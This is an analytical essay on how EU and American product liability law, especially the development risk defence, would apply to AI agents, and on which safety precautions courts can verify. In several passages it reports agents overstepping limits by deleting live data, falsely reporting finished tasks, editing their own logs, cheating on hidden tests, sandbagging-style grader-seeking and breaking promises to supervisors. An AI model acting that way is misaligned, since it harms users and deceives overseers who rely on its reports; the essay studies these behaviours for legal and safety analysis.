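Article 11 excuses the manufacturer if it proves that the "objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The relevant time is when the product reached the market or the period in which the manufacturer controlled it. A manufacturer keeps control for as long as it can supply software updates, which for most agents means until it stops supporting them. If a university publishes a way to find the fault six months after release, the manufacturer can hardly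 rely on what was known at release to excuse a later accident. The wording leaves open whether knowledge that emerges after an accident also counts if the manufacturer still controls the agent.

The directive also makes it easier to prove a defect. A claimant with a plausible case can obtain relevant evidence from the manufacturer, subject to proportionality and the protection of trade secrets. The court presumes that the product was defective if the manufacturer withholds this evidence or if the product had an "obvious malfunction" in ordinary use. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court also presumes a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely. The manufacturer can rebut all these presumptions.

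The owner of the photographs might therefore win without learning anything about how the maker tested. But the maker could still raise the development risk defence, which an internal report of the fault would defeat, so disclosure still matters. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) warns companies that in-house lawyers' communications are not privileged in many member states.

### Where the defence applies

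Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. In August, Reed Smith counted three that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft legislation, seven that had taken first steps, and five with no visible progress (Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain). Germany has since finished too. Its parliament passed an act in October that takes effect on 9 December (Nicolas, 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*).

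Most of the states whose plans are known will keep the defence. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025, updated August 2026) lists Croatia, Cyprus, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Germany, Hungary, the Netherlands, Slovakia and Sweden. Some of these make exceptions for particular products, such as certain medicines in Hungary. Finland has long excluded the defence, and its draft continues to do so. Luxembourg also excluded it under the 1985 directive.

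A state that already excludes the defence may continue to do so. Any other state can remove it only for specific categories of product, and must show that the measure is proportionate and serves the public interest. Such a state could therefore try to remove it for AI agents but not for products in general.

### What counts as knowledge

The 1985 directive contained a similar defence, and the leading decision on its meaning is the European Court of Justice's *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997). The British statute excused a producer if makers of similar products could not have been expected to discover the defect. The European Commission complained that this wording let companies escape liability by being as careful as others in their trade, which would have turned strict liability into negligence. According to the case summary *Commission v United Kingdom (Judgment)*,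 the court found no infringement because the statute also contained an overriding provision on its interpretation.

The complaint failed, but the court set a demanding standard for the defence. The law judges producers against the most advanced knowledge anywhere, whatever their industry ordinarily does, and presumes that they have that knowledge. But the knowledge must have been accessible. Mondaq's *Hepatitis C Judgment* reports that the court's Advocate General, an independent adviser, illustrated this limit by contrasting an American university study in an international English-language journal with similar research published only in Chinese in a local journal.

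The accessibility limit now excludes much less research. Mondaq's *Article 7(e) of the Product Liability Directive* suggested that AI tools for searching scientific literature could make more of that literature accessible. An AI company could hardly persuade a court today that a Chinese paper on agent failures was inaccessible to it.

Following industry custom is therefore no defence. If academics have published a test for whether agents ignore a label marking a database as live, the fault is discoverable even if no company runs the test. A maker that expects to pay for the resulting accidents has a reason to run the test properly without waiting for its rivals.

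In the second decision, the Queen's Bench Division's *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), 114 people sued in England after blood or blood products infected them with hepatitis C. For part of the period in question, the blood authorities knew that some donations carried the infection but could not tell which. Mr Justice Burton held that the blood was defective. He rejected the defence because the risk was known, and considered it irrelevant that nobody could detect the defect in an individual bag, as CMS's *The Hepatitis C case* explains.

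His reason was that a producer who knows of a risk should not be able to keep supplying the product and leave the victims to bear the loss merely because it cannot pick out the bad items. The producer had to accept responsibility, through insurance or otherwise, even if it was obliged to supply the product. But Burton accepted that the defence could still apply to a product that departs from its maker's standard while the problem behind the bad items was unknown.

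German courts reach a similar result in a different way. According to Gerhard Wagner, the Federal Court of Justice allows the development risk defence for defects in design and instructions but not for manufacturing defects, which producers know they cannot wholly eliminate. This makes Herbosch's proposal to class inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect somewhat important, because a German court that accepted it would presumably deny the agent maker the defence.

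### Is an unforeseen agent failure undiscoverable?

It is well known in the industry that agents sometimes exceed their instructions, and OpenAI has measured how often some of its models take destructive actions. An agent maker could therefore be in the same position as the blood authorities, knowing that some sessions will go wrong but not which ones. If so, it sells the agent at its own risk, and the defence never covers an agent that exceeds its instructions, however unusual the cause.

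This answer is too broad, because everyone also knows that new medicines can have unexpected side effects. If that counted as knowledge of every side effect, the defence would never apply to a medicine. The blood authorities, by contrast, knew of a particular hazard, a form of hepatitis that transfusions could transmit, and lacked only a way to detect it in a given bag of blood.

Suppose instead that the agent erased the photographs because of the backup fault described earlier, which makes it treat backup copies as clutter on long tasks. Nobody has reported this fault, and knowing in general that agents overstep would not lead an engineer to look at backups. A court might therefore treat this fault as unknown, which fits Burton's remark that the defence can apply while the underlying problem is unknown.

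The maker would still have to prove that nobody *could* have discovered the fault. If the fault appears in one long session in 10,000, simulating 30,000 long sessions has a 95 percent chance of showing it at least once. Simulation is an ordinary method, so the fault is discoverable even if nobody has looked for it. The maker's defence is strongest when no existing test would trigger the fault, perhaps because it arises only when agents from two companies work on the same files in a way nobody has studied.

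| Fault | If knowledge of the general tendency is enough | If the court asks about the particular fault |
|---|---|---|
| The agent oversteps at a known rate, but nobody can predict in which session | No defence | No defence |
| The agent has an unreported fault that existing tests would reveal | No defence | No defence |
| The agent has an unreported fault that no existing test would reveal | No defence | Defence, until someone reports the fault or publishes a way to find it |

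The choice between the two answers therefore matters only for the third kind of fault. Even there, the maker has to prove that no method available when it released the agent could have found the fault. This is difficult with software because a claimant's expert can rerun the agent after the accident, and if such a method reproduces the fault, the defence fails. Records of wide-ranging tests that found nothing would help the maker, which gives it some reason to test deeply and keep the results.

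A maker might also use the industry's general knowledge to argue that an agent is not defective if everyone expects it to overstep occasionally. A product is defective under the directive only if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. But the public may expect more safety than specialists do, and Burton refused to lower the safety expected of blood even though the risk was unavoidable.

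### American law and the use of hindsight

American courts usually excuse unknowable risks without needing a separate defence. Under the American Law Institute's 1998 rule, courts judge designs and warnings by *foreseeable* risks, so a plaintiff generally has to show that the danger was knowable, whereas in Europe the manufacturer has to prove that it was not. American lawyers often discuss the issue as "state of the art", a phrase some courts have used to mean industry custom or the best feasible technology, and others the limit of scientific knowledge. Only the last meaning corresponds to the European test. An agent maker could satisfy a test based on custom by doing no more safety work than its rivals.

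New Jersey's highest court rejected the defence in *Beshada v. Johns-Manville Products Corp.* (1982), refusing to let asbestos companies argue that the dangers they had failed to warn about were undiscoverable. It reasoned that the state of the art depends partly on how much an industry spends on safety research, so holding companies liable for undiscovered hazards gives them a reason to spend more. Two years later, in *Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories*, the court limited that decision to its facts. It let a drug company argue that it had not known of the danger, but required the company to prove that the information had not been available.

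In *Should Products Liability Be Based on Hindsight?* (1998), the law professor Omri Ben-Shahar examined whether courts should judge a design by what was knowable when the company sold the product or by what people know at the time of the trial. The earlier example of the backup fault illustrates the difference. The fault had a 20 percent chance of existing, would cause $30 million of expected harm and would cost $8 million to remove. Suppose that no existing method could detect it, so the $1 million study would have to develop a new one.

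If the court considers only what was knowable at the time of sale, a maker that does nothing owes no damages. A court using hindsight will see that $8 million of retraining would have prevented $30 million of harm. As under strict liability, doing nothing then costs the maker $6 million on average and studying first costs $2.6 million, so the maker does the study. A hindsight test is still more lenient than full strict liability, because the court would find the design reasonable and award nothing if removing the fault would have cost $40 million.

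Judging defects in hindsight disadvantages a company that has already sold many copies, because any later discovery, including its own, can show that the earlier versions were defective.

### How the defence affects research

Under the European defence, a maker gains nothing from knowing less than the rest of the world. This improves on negligence judged by actual knowledge, under which a maker could profit from not investigating a suspected fault. The maker has to follow published research and apply it, and must pay damages if it does so badly. But the defence removes the financial reason to discover faults that nobody yet knows how to find.

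Research of this kind can even leave the whole industry worse off. Suppose four companies sell agents that may have the backup fault, and that the figures above apply to each company. Developing a method to detect the fault would cost $3 million. Once the method was public, each company could apply it for $1 million and retrain its agent if necessary. The table gives expected values in millions of dollars.

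| | Strict liability without the defence | Strict liability with the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to each company if nobody devises the method | 6 | 0 |
| Cost to each company once the method is public | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Effect of publication on each company | Saves 3.4 | Loses 2.6 |
| Effect of publication on all victims together | None, because they recover in full either way | Gain 24 |

Without the defence, one company would devise the method alone, because spending $3 million would save it $3.4 million, and its rivals would benefit for free. With the defence, spending the $3 million would make the company and its rivals liable for a risk that their customers now bear. The rivals would then prefer that nobody did the research, rather than wait for someone else to do it.

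Keeping the method secret would not solve the company's problem. If the company used the method and found the fault, it could no longer claim that the fault was undiscoverable, but its rivals still could, because they would have no access to the finding.

Universities and public institutes don't face this liability, and the defence gives their research more influence over the makers that do. When they publish a way to find a fault, every maker that still controls its agents loses the defence for that fault and so has a reason to look for it. A maker that wants to keep the defence therefore has a motive to restrict outsiders' access to its models.

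Supporters of the defence argue that it protects innovation. A study for the European Commission, which Mondaq's *European Commission's Third Report on the Product Liability Directive* attributes to the research institute Fondazione Rosselli, concluded that the defence reduces the risks of innovating, saves companies from diverting research money into insurance and pushes them to keep up with the state of the art. The defence does push companies to keep up, but strict liability without it would do the same and also reward research beyond the state of the art. Like Ramakrishnan's objection that strict liability makes companies too cautious, the argument about innovation is strongest where the public gets much of the benefit free and no affordable research could have found the danger.

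Experience suggests that the defence has brought little benefit and done little damage. Gerhard Wagner knows of no case in 40 years in which a German manufacturer used it successfully. He takes this as a reason to keep the defence, since it has left no significant gaps in liability. The same record is equally a reason to doubt that innovation depends on the defence, although a defence can influence settlements and insurance premiums without ever succeeding in court. The record also comes mostly from physical products, whose makers could usually predict their behaviour better than the maker of an AI agent can.

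German law does not allow the defence for authorised products containing genetically modified organisms. Gerhard Wagner attributes this exception to the particular difficulty of foreseeing the harm such products may cause. He sees no reason to extend it and thinks any wider exclusion should apply to all products. But the difficulty of foreseeing harm is also a reason to exclude the defence for AI agents, especially where only their makers have the access needed to discover how they fail.

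## Which agent precautions a court can verify

The calculations so far treated every precaution as either verifiable or hidden, but many real ones lie somewhere in between. Four questions help to place them:

- Does the precaution leave a record?
- Can an injured person obtain the record?
- Can a court say how much of the precaution would have been enough?
- Can the injured person tie its absence to the harm?

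A plaintiff who sues for negligence usually has to succeed on all four. If the dental clinics had an independent 80 percent chance on each, they would win only 41 percent of the time. In the earlier example, a maker that skipped deep testing would then expect to pay about $1.6 million of the $4 million of harm that testing prevents, less than the $2 million that testing costs.

The table ranks nine precautions from the most easily verified to the most hidden. Discovery is the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can demand the other's documents and testimony.

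| Precaution | Record | Access for an injured person | Can a court say how much is enough? | Link between its absence and the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission limits and confirmation steps | Product settings | Easy, often through the customer | Usually | Strong |
| Action logs and a stop function | Product features and stored logs | Usually possible | Usually | Strong for a stop function if someone was watching |
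| Repair of reported faults | Dated reports and software changes | From the person who reported the fault, or in discovery | Often | Strong if the same fault caused the harm |
| Whether the maker ran a pre-release test | Test report | Sometimes public, otherwise in discovery | Mainly by comparison with other makers | Depends on whether the test would have found the fault |
| How deep and varied the tests were | Partial | Discovery | Rarely | Uncertain |
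| How attentive monitoring was | Alerts, but not attention | Discovery | Rarely | Uncertain |
| Propensity research | Only what researchers wrote down | Discovery, unless published | No agreed standard | Weak |
| Behavioural robustness achieved by training | Only the model itself | Requires access to the model | No agreed measure | Weak |
| Studies never commissioned | None, unless someone proposed them | Usually nothing to obtain | No | Very weak |

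### Precautions visible in the product

A court can readily verify permission limits and confirmation steps because anyone with the product can see them. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025, using public information and correspondence with developers. Three agents that run commands on a user's computer asked for confirmation before sensitive operations such as editing files. Four browser agents asked only at high-risk steps such as payments.

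Twenty of the 30 agents had a documented way to pause or stop them, while four that could act autonomously had none. Only ten gave users a detailed trace of their actions. A log prevents little harm by itself, but without one a plaintiff may be unable to prove what the agent did.

The log should not depend on the agent's own account. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make agents fail. The agents had email accounts, stored files and command-line access. In several cases an agent reported that it had finished a task when the state of the system showed otherwise. One agent had no tool for deleting a confidential email, so it disabled its email program without properly checking that the information was gone. The agents could also edit their own memory files, including their daily logs. In the database example, the database's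 record of commands would therefore be better evidence than anything the agent wrote afterwards.

It is also fairly easy to prove that a maker knew about a reported fault, because the person who reported it keeps a dated copy. Staufer and colleagues found that 18 of the 30 agents had programmes for outsiders to report security flaws. A court can compare the date of the report with the date of the repair, but it will be harder to tell whether the repair removed the cause or only stopped the particular example in the report.

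### What a passed test proves

A plaintiff can often show whether a test took place. OpenAI published a list of the areas in which outside organisations had tested GPT-5, including deception and offensive hacking. Information about complete agents is scarcer. Only four of the 30 agents in the index had their own system card. Developers disclosed no internal safety results for 25, and Staufer and colleagues found no information about outside testing for 23. Of the 240 safety entries in the index, 135 were empty.

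An empty entry means only that the researchers found nothing public, so the maker may still have tested the agent. A system card for the underlying model doesn't supply the missing information, because an agent's behaviour also depends on its tools, memory and permissions. Staufer and colleagues warn that such cards can give buyers and regulators false assurance.

The depth of testing is much harder to judge. In 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, had relatively little time to test OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, METR expected that more effort would produce higher scores, and said that testing capabilities before release was not enough by itself. An accurate record that METR had tested the models would not show how much more a longer test might have found.

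Courts also have no agreed list of situations in which a maker should test an agent. Alignment tests often place a model in a simulated high-stakes situation instead of ordinary use. In a 2025 passage quoted by VentureBeat, Anthropic said that designing these situations involves "an enormous number of degrees of freedom" and that no single team can explore them all. Two careful teams could therefore test the same agent and report different results.

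A model can also pass a test for the wrong reasons. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model used its intermediate submissions to extract information about hidden tests. It had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had evaluated with the same setup. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three further reasons why testing the finished model is not enough:

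- Some of the worst risks arise while a company uses a model internally, before release.
- Many risks depend on the company's procedures as well as on the model.
- Models may recognise that they are being tested.

A court can also verify only some aspects of monitoring. Twelve of the 30 agents in the index gave users either no usage monitoring or only a notice when they reached a limit, which a court could easily establish. Where a person reviews alerts, the records may show when they dismissed an alert but not how carefully they read it. Kolt doubts that conventional monitoring will work for agents that act at superhuman speed and make decisions nobody can interpret. After an accident as fast as the PocketOS deletion, a plaintiff could hardly show that a more attentive person would have prevented it, although an automatic block might have.

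### A propensity study in detail

Propensity research can be hard to judge even when its results are public. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied whether training teaches a model to seek high scores from its grader, the automated process that scores its work. This tendency, which they call reward-seeking, is difficult to detect because a model trying to serve its users and a model trying to score well behave identically whenever the same behavior achieves both.

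The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore gave models false beliefs in which users' preferences conflicted with what the grader rewarded. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded one style of code and users preferred another. The second set swapped the two styles. The documents described only what users preferred and what the grader rewarded, so a model could not simply copy an AI system's behaviour from them.

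Both copies then did the same programming tasks. For any behaviour, the basic measure was:

gap = rate when the grader wants it and the other party does not − rate when the other party wants it and the grader does not

A large positive gap means the model's behaviour favours the grader. The researchers converted the rates to log-odds before averaging because a very common or very rare behaviour has little room to change in percentage points. They needed to describe both sides' preferences because, in early trials, models responded as if one party shared another's preferences.

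To check the method, the researchers trained one version of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, to please the grader, another to please users and a third to please OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right party in most comparisons, but the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks. The researchers think this was mainly because that version had learned its preference weakly.

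They then applied the method to four stages of an o3 training run that included no safety training. On average across 14 sets of programming tasks, the model increasingly sided with the grader as training progressed. Comparisons that did not involve the grader changed much less.

The most striking result came from a test of honesty, in which the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a particular editing tool and could then complete its task only by breaking the promise. The documents described either a grader that rewarded completing tasks and OpenAI leadership that wanted honesty, or the reverse.

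| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A second test, which pressured the model to falsify regulatory reports, produced the same pattern. The researchers also examined two models whose training by Redwood Research had taught them to cheat on programming tests. On one choice of coding style, the average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 points for Kimi K2.5.

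The late version of o3 would thus have looked honest in a test where it believed honesty earned a reward. But the study covers one training run and mostly short tasks, and it does not show how the released o3 behaves. The increase during training was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks but smaller and mixed on the other two, and the researchers don't know why.

The researchers had to revise their documents and training method many times before the results became reliable. They warn that a failure to find anything in a new model might be due to a poor setup. A court would face the same uncertainty if an agent maker produced a study reporting no dangerous tendency. The agent might be well behaved, or the study's researchers might have stopped refining the method too early. To find out which, a plaintiff's expert would need to retrain copies of the maker's model, possibly including unfinished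 versions.

Behavioural robustness is even harder to prove, because it concerns situations that nobody has tried. Reading an agent's explanations may not help. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of being aware of a grader in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, even though neither the instructions nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. Studies that the maker never commissioned are the hardest to prove, because a plaintiff can only guess what they would have found. An exception is a study that an employee proposed in writing and a manager refused.

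### What experts could show about the deleted records

Suppose the clinics sue for negligence after the database agent deletes their live records. Their expert would begin with the database's log, which shows the deletion command and the account that issued it. If the agent didn't ask anyone for confirmation, the expert could point to other agents that do and estimate what a confirmation step would have cost. Rerunning the task with that step in place would show whether the agent would have asked before deleting the records.

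The maker might reply that it had supplied the approval step but the software firm had switched it off. This is plausible, since some agents let customers do this. HubSpot's agents, for example, require approval by default but can run without it when an event triggers them. The history of the product's settings should resolve the dispute.

If the firm did switch the step off, the clinics would have to argue that better testing would have revealed the agent's tendency to delete live data. Their expert could rebuild the situation and run the agent repeatedly. If the agent deletes the records in one session in 200, about 600 reruns would have a 95 percent chance of reproducing the deletion at least once, which would be good evidence that the fault exists.

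The expert's test would be weaker evidence that a careful maker would have found the fault, because the expert already knows which situation to rebuild. If that situation arises in only one ordinary session in 5,000, the deletion occurs once in a million sessions. A maker that simulated ordinary sessions at random would need about three million of them for the same 95 percent chance of seeing a deletion. Its expert could present 20,000 clean sessions as a serious effort. The clinics' expert would answer that a careful maker tries dangerous situations deliberately. The court would then have to decide which dangerous situations the maker should have thought of.

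The clinics could show that the maker had received a monitoring alert and done nothing. If there was no alert, they would have to argue about how sensitive the monitor should have been. Their expert could show that methods for propensity research existed, such as those of Højmark and colleagues, but probably could not show that a similar study would have led the maker to fix this fault.

All this depends on the expert still being able to run the same agent. Nearly all the agents in the index rely on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. A maker that builds on another company's model may be unable to provide the version that caused the accident, and may never have seen that company's training records.

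### Retained logs and safety cases

Developers can make some precautions easier to verify. The simplest way is to save the exact model version, instructions and tool settings for each session, along with a log that the agent cannot change. An expert could then rerun the session that led to the accident. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent was also the only agent in the index that attached a cryptographic signature to its requests to websites, which makes it easier to prove which actions were its own.

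A safety case could help determine how much precaution is enough. It is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. Kierans and colleagues trace the method to nuclear energy and other safety-critical industries. They also point to aviation, where standards require companies to document software throughout its life so that authorities can audit it. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that outside assessors try to verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims.

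Suppose the maker of the database agent states in its safety case that its monitor blocks every command that would delete more than 1,000 records. If one command then deletes 50,000 records, the claim was false. The court would still have to decide whether the maker had been careless, but it could start from a standard the maker set for itself. Makers may respond with vaguer claims, so a safety case helps most when someone else can insist on specific ones.

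### Outside assessors

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began bringing in outside assessors. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR would have access similar to an employee's, to close the gap between what evaluators and the company understand about its systems. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members use company equipment. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert safeguards.

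Assessors can see work that would otherwise stay hidden. METR (2026) had already reviewed Anthropic's written argument about the risks of automated AI research and expected the company to change the public text in line with its review. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the reviewers read five passages withheld from the public and a draft of an internal review, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of their questions. An assessor's opinion on whether a company did enough could help a court that has no standard of its own.

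An injured person may still be unable to get the evidence behind that opinion. Сизов (2026) writes in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can remove certain kinds of information, including customer data, communications with lawyers and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

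OpenAI's terms with Apollo Research particularly restrict evidence from conversations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo Research as saying that it cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can say so. This matters for hidden precautions because an assessor may learn only in conversation that a researcher reran a failed test until it passed. Mowshowitz welcomes the assessments but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

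A recent dispute shows how difficult access can be. A British parliamentary committee asked Anthropic for the unredacted version of another METR report, about how far AI is speeding up the company's research. On December 4, 2026, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused because the material was commercially sensitive, and accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by December 11. A court can order a company to produce documents and can keep them confidential, so a plaintiff might obtain more than the committee has. But courts often protect communications with lawyers, which gives companies a reason to route sensitive findings through their lawyers.

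Critics also question whether the assessors are independent. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, close social ties to AI companies and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, although Anthropic itself says that pooled or government funding would be better. Until standards exist for these evaluations, a court will have little basis for choosing between two assessors who disagree about whether a maker tested enough.

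### When effort shifts to what leaves a record

Making part of a precaution visible to courts can also lead the maker to put less effort into the rest. Under negligence, a maker will do the cheaper work if a court accepts it as due care, as with the shallow study of the backup fault. If courts accept a standard set of documented tests, the maker may also take researchers off deeper work it was doing for its own reasons and assign them to those tests.

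Public documents show a similar imbalance. Makers cite a published safety framework for half of the agents in the index, but disclose internal safety results for only five. Staufer and colleagues describe the selective disclosure they found as a weaker form of "safety-washing". HubSpot, for example, names the firm that tested its agents' security but does not disclose the methods or results. The index cannot show whether makers moved effort away from undisclosed work, but it shows that a company can publish a framework without publishing evidence that its agents are safe.

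A maker might also retrain its agent until it passes every documented test, and the agent might learn to recognise what the tests reward without becoming safer elsewhere. Højmark and colleagues warn that alignment training may increasingly teach capable models to do this. In one of their transcripts, GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between the grader and users as a test and wrote the code that users preferred.

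Assessors can reduce this danger by examining a company's tests and choosing new ones. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception. METR will set its own priorities when it searches OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run for failures that existing tests missed. A company gains less from training a model to pass particular tests if it does not know which situations the assessor will test.

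## What lawsuits have revealed about safety work inside companies

For many of the precautions ranked above as harder to verify, the only evidence is in the company's files, so an injured person needs discovery to get it. Discovery covers emails and data as well as formal reports, and employees must answer questions under oath, but the material must be relevant to the dispute. A plaintiff who has to prove carelessness can ask who knew of a danger, when they knew and what they decided, while one who has to prove only that a product caused the harm has a weaker claim to see those files.

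### Reputation as a deterrent

Jacob and Shapira (2022), in *An Information-Production Theory of Liability Rules*, defend negligence because its lawsuits reveal more about companies. Outsiders can learn from a negligence suit whether a company could have avoided the harm and how it compares with its rivals, and customers can then go elsewhere. Outsiders learn little more from a strict liability suit than that harm occurred.

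The evidence that companies and professionals fear this exposure is indirect. In the 1990s, doctors' organisations in several countries lobbied to be judged under strict liability, even though they would have lost more cases. Jacob and Shapira infer that doctors feared the inquiry more than the damages, which their insurers usually paid. They also cite Mark Mitchell and Michael Maloney's study of airline crashes, which found that share prices fell when the *Wall Street Journal* blamed the airline's failings, such as poor maintenance, but not when it blamed outside causes such as unexpected weather. Jacob and Shapira call the evidence for the reputational benefits of litigation only suggestive.

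In the database example, the risk of losing business could lead a maker to test deeply even if courts never held it liable. A maker with only the confirmation step has a 6 percent chance of an accident each year. Suppose discovery after an accident always exposed its shallow testing and cost it $50 million in lost business, while a maker that had tested deeply lost nothing. Skipping deep testing would then cost an average of $3 million a year, more than the $2 million cost of testing. If discovery exposed the shallow testing only half the time, the expected loss would be $1.5 million and the maker would skip deep testing.

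A company may lose much less business when strangers suffer the harm. According to research that Jacob and Shapira cite, investors punish companies severely for deceiving customers but only mildly for polluting. The agent maker might therefore lose few sales because of the clinics' losses, although other buyers would notice that the software firm had lost its data too. Customers also have little reason to switch if every rival faces the same accusation.

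Ramakrishnan accepts that the argument for negligence has force, and cites research showing that private litigants' investigations helped start car recalls. But he keeps his malfunction doctrine, which would spare some victims from proving carelessness. He thinks it is arguably wrong to make someone with a strong claim bear extra cost and risk so that the public can learn from the case. He also expects plaintiffs to look for carelessness anyway, in the hope of winning punitive damages.

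### Settlements and sealed files

Most lawsuits settle, and Jacob and Shapira report that most settlements are confidential. Companies pay extra for confidentiality, and a plaintiff who receives a generous offer has little reason to refuse it for the public's sake.

Secrecy doesn't remove the penalty entirely. If publicity would cost the agent maker $50 million, the maker would pay up to that much more to keep the case secret, and the worse its files looked, the more it would pay. But if plaintiffs could extract only $25 million, the maker would again save money by not testing. Secrecy would also keep other customers from learning anything from the case.

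A lawsuit can leave a public record even if it settles. The *Chicago Tribune* used depositions and other documents from parents' lawsuits to expose defective cribs and car seats, although the manufacturers had settled. Jacob and Shapira consider compulsory private arbitration worse than a secret settlement, because reporters may not be able to count the complaints. An agent maker could require arbitration in its contract with the software firm, but the clinics have no contract with the agent maker.

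Jacob and Shapira suggest that once several people, perhaps five, have sued over the same defect, courts should release basic details of the earlier cases. They do not propose banning secret settlements, because companies might then settle before anyone had filed a claim.

### The chatbot suits against OpenAI

In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself. As Ramakrishnan recounts, they also allege that Altman moved the launch of the GPT-4o model up to May 13, 2024, one day ahead of Google's Gemini, and that this "compressed months of planned safety evaluation into just one week". They say Altman "personally overruled" safety staff who wanted more time for red teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave).

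According to Fortune (2025), the family also alleges that OpenAI's systems detected how serious their son's conversations had become, but that OpenAI did not end them. All these claims remain allegations, and they concern a chatbot, not an agent.

Several other plaintiffs make similar allegations about the launch, including a bank acting for the estate of Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her and then himself. The bank also alleges that Microsoft approved the release through a joint safety board, knowing that OpenAI had cut testing short. These allegations do not independently confirm one another, because the plaintiffs may all rely on the same source. The plaintiffs made them in their initial complaints, before discovery, so the account of the single week must have come from another source, perhaps press reports or former employees.

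Ramakrishnan treats these suits as evidence that plaintiffs will investigate carelessness even when they don't have to prove it. The suits are weak evidence for this, because the parents in the *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* claim both strict product liability and negligence. They would need evidence of carelessness for the negligence claims even if punitive damages did not exist.

The cases have moved slowly. In February 2026, a San Francisco court coordinated twelve of them, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The court also suspended them, including any discovery motions, until a judge was assigned. On August 4, Judge Ethan Schulman approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, as MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports. A related suit over the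 Adams killing is proceeding in federal court, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI, in separate suits, on October 14, 2026. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, note that the eight share the same outside lawyers and that their complaints contain large identical passages. The number of suits therefore overstates how much independent evidence there is.

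Plaintiffs can obtain records of conversations more easily than records of research. OpenAI filed transcripts of Adam Raine's chats under seal, and said in December 2025 that the family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed. In another case, a woman said her former boyfriend was using ChatGPT to plan threats against her. A judge ordered OpenAI to hand over his chat logs within eight days of her lawsuit, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. Such logs show how the model behaved, but not how thoroughly the company had tested it.

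### The Tesla Autopilot verdict

*Benavides v. Tesla* has gone further than the chatbot suits. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with the Autopilot driver-assistance system in Key Largo, Florida. He bent down to look for his phone, went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injured Dillon Angulo, who were both standing beside the vehicle.

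In August 2025, a jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that the jury awarded $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. Electrek (2026) reports that Tesla had rejected a $60 million settlement, which would have avoided the trial.

Some of the evidence at the trial was already public. Tesla objected that the jury should not have heard Elon Musk's past claims about Autopilot, but the judge disagreed. The plaintiffs' lead lawyer argued that even the name "Autopilot" showed a willingness to mislead people, according to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million in Autopilot crash*. This evidence concerns what Tesla told drivers and does little to show whether the company had done enough research on how drivers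 behave when a car does most of the steering.

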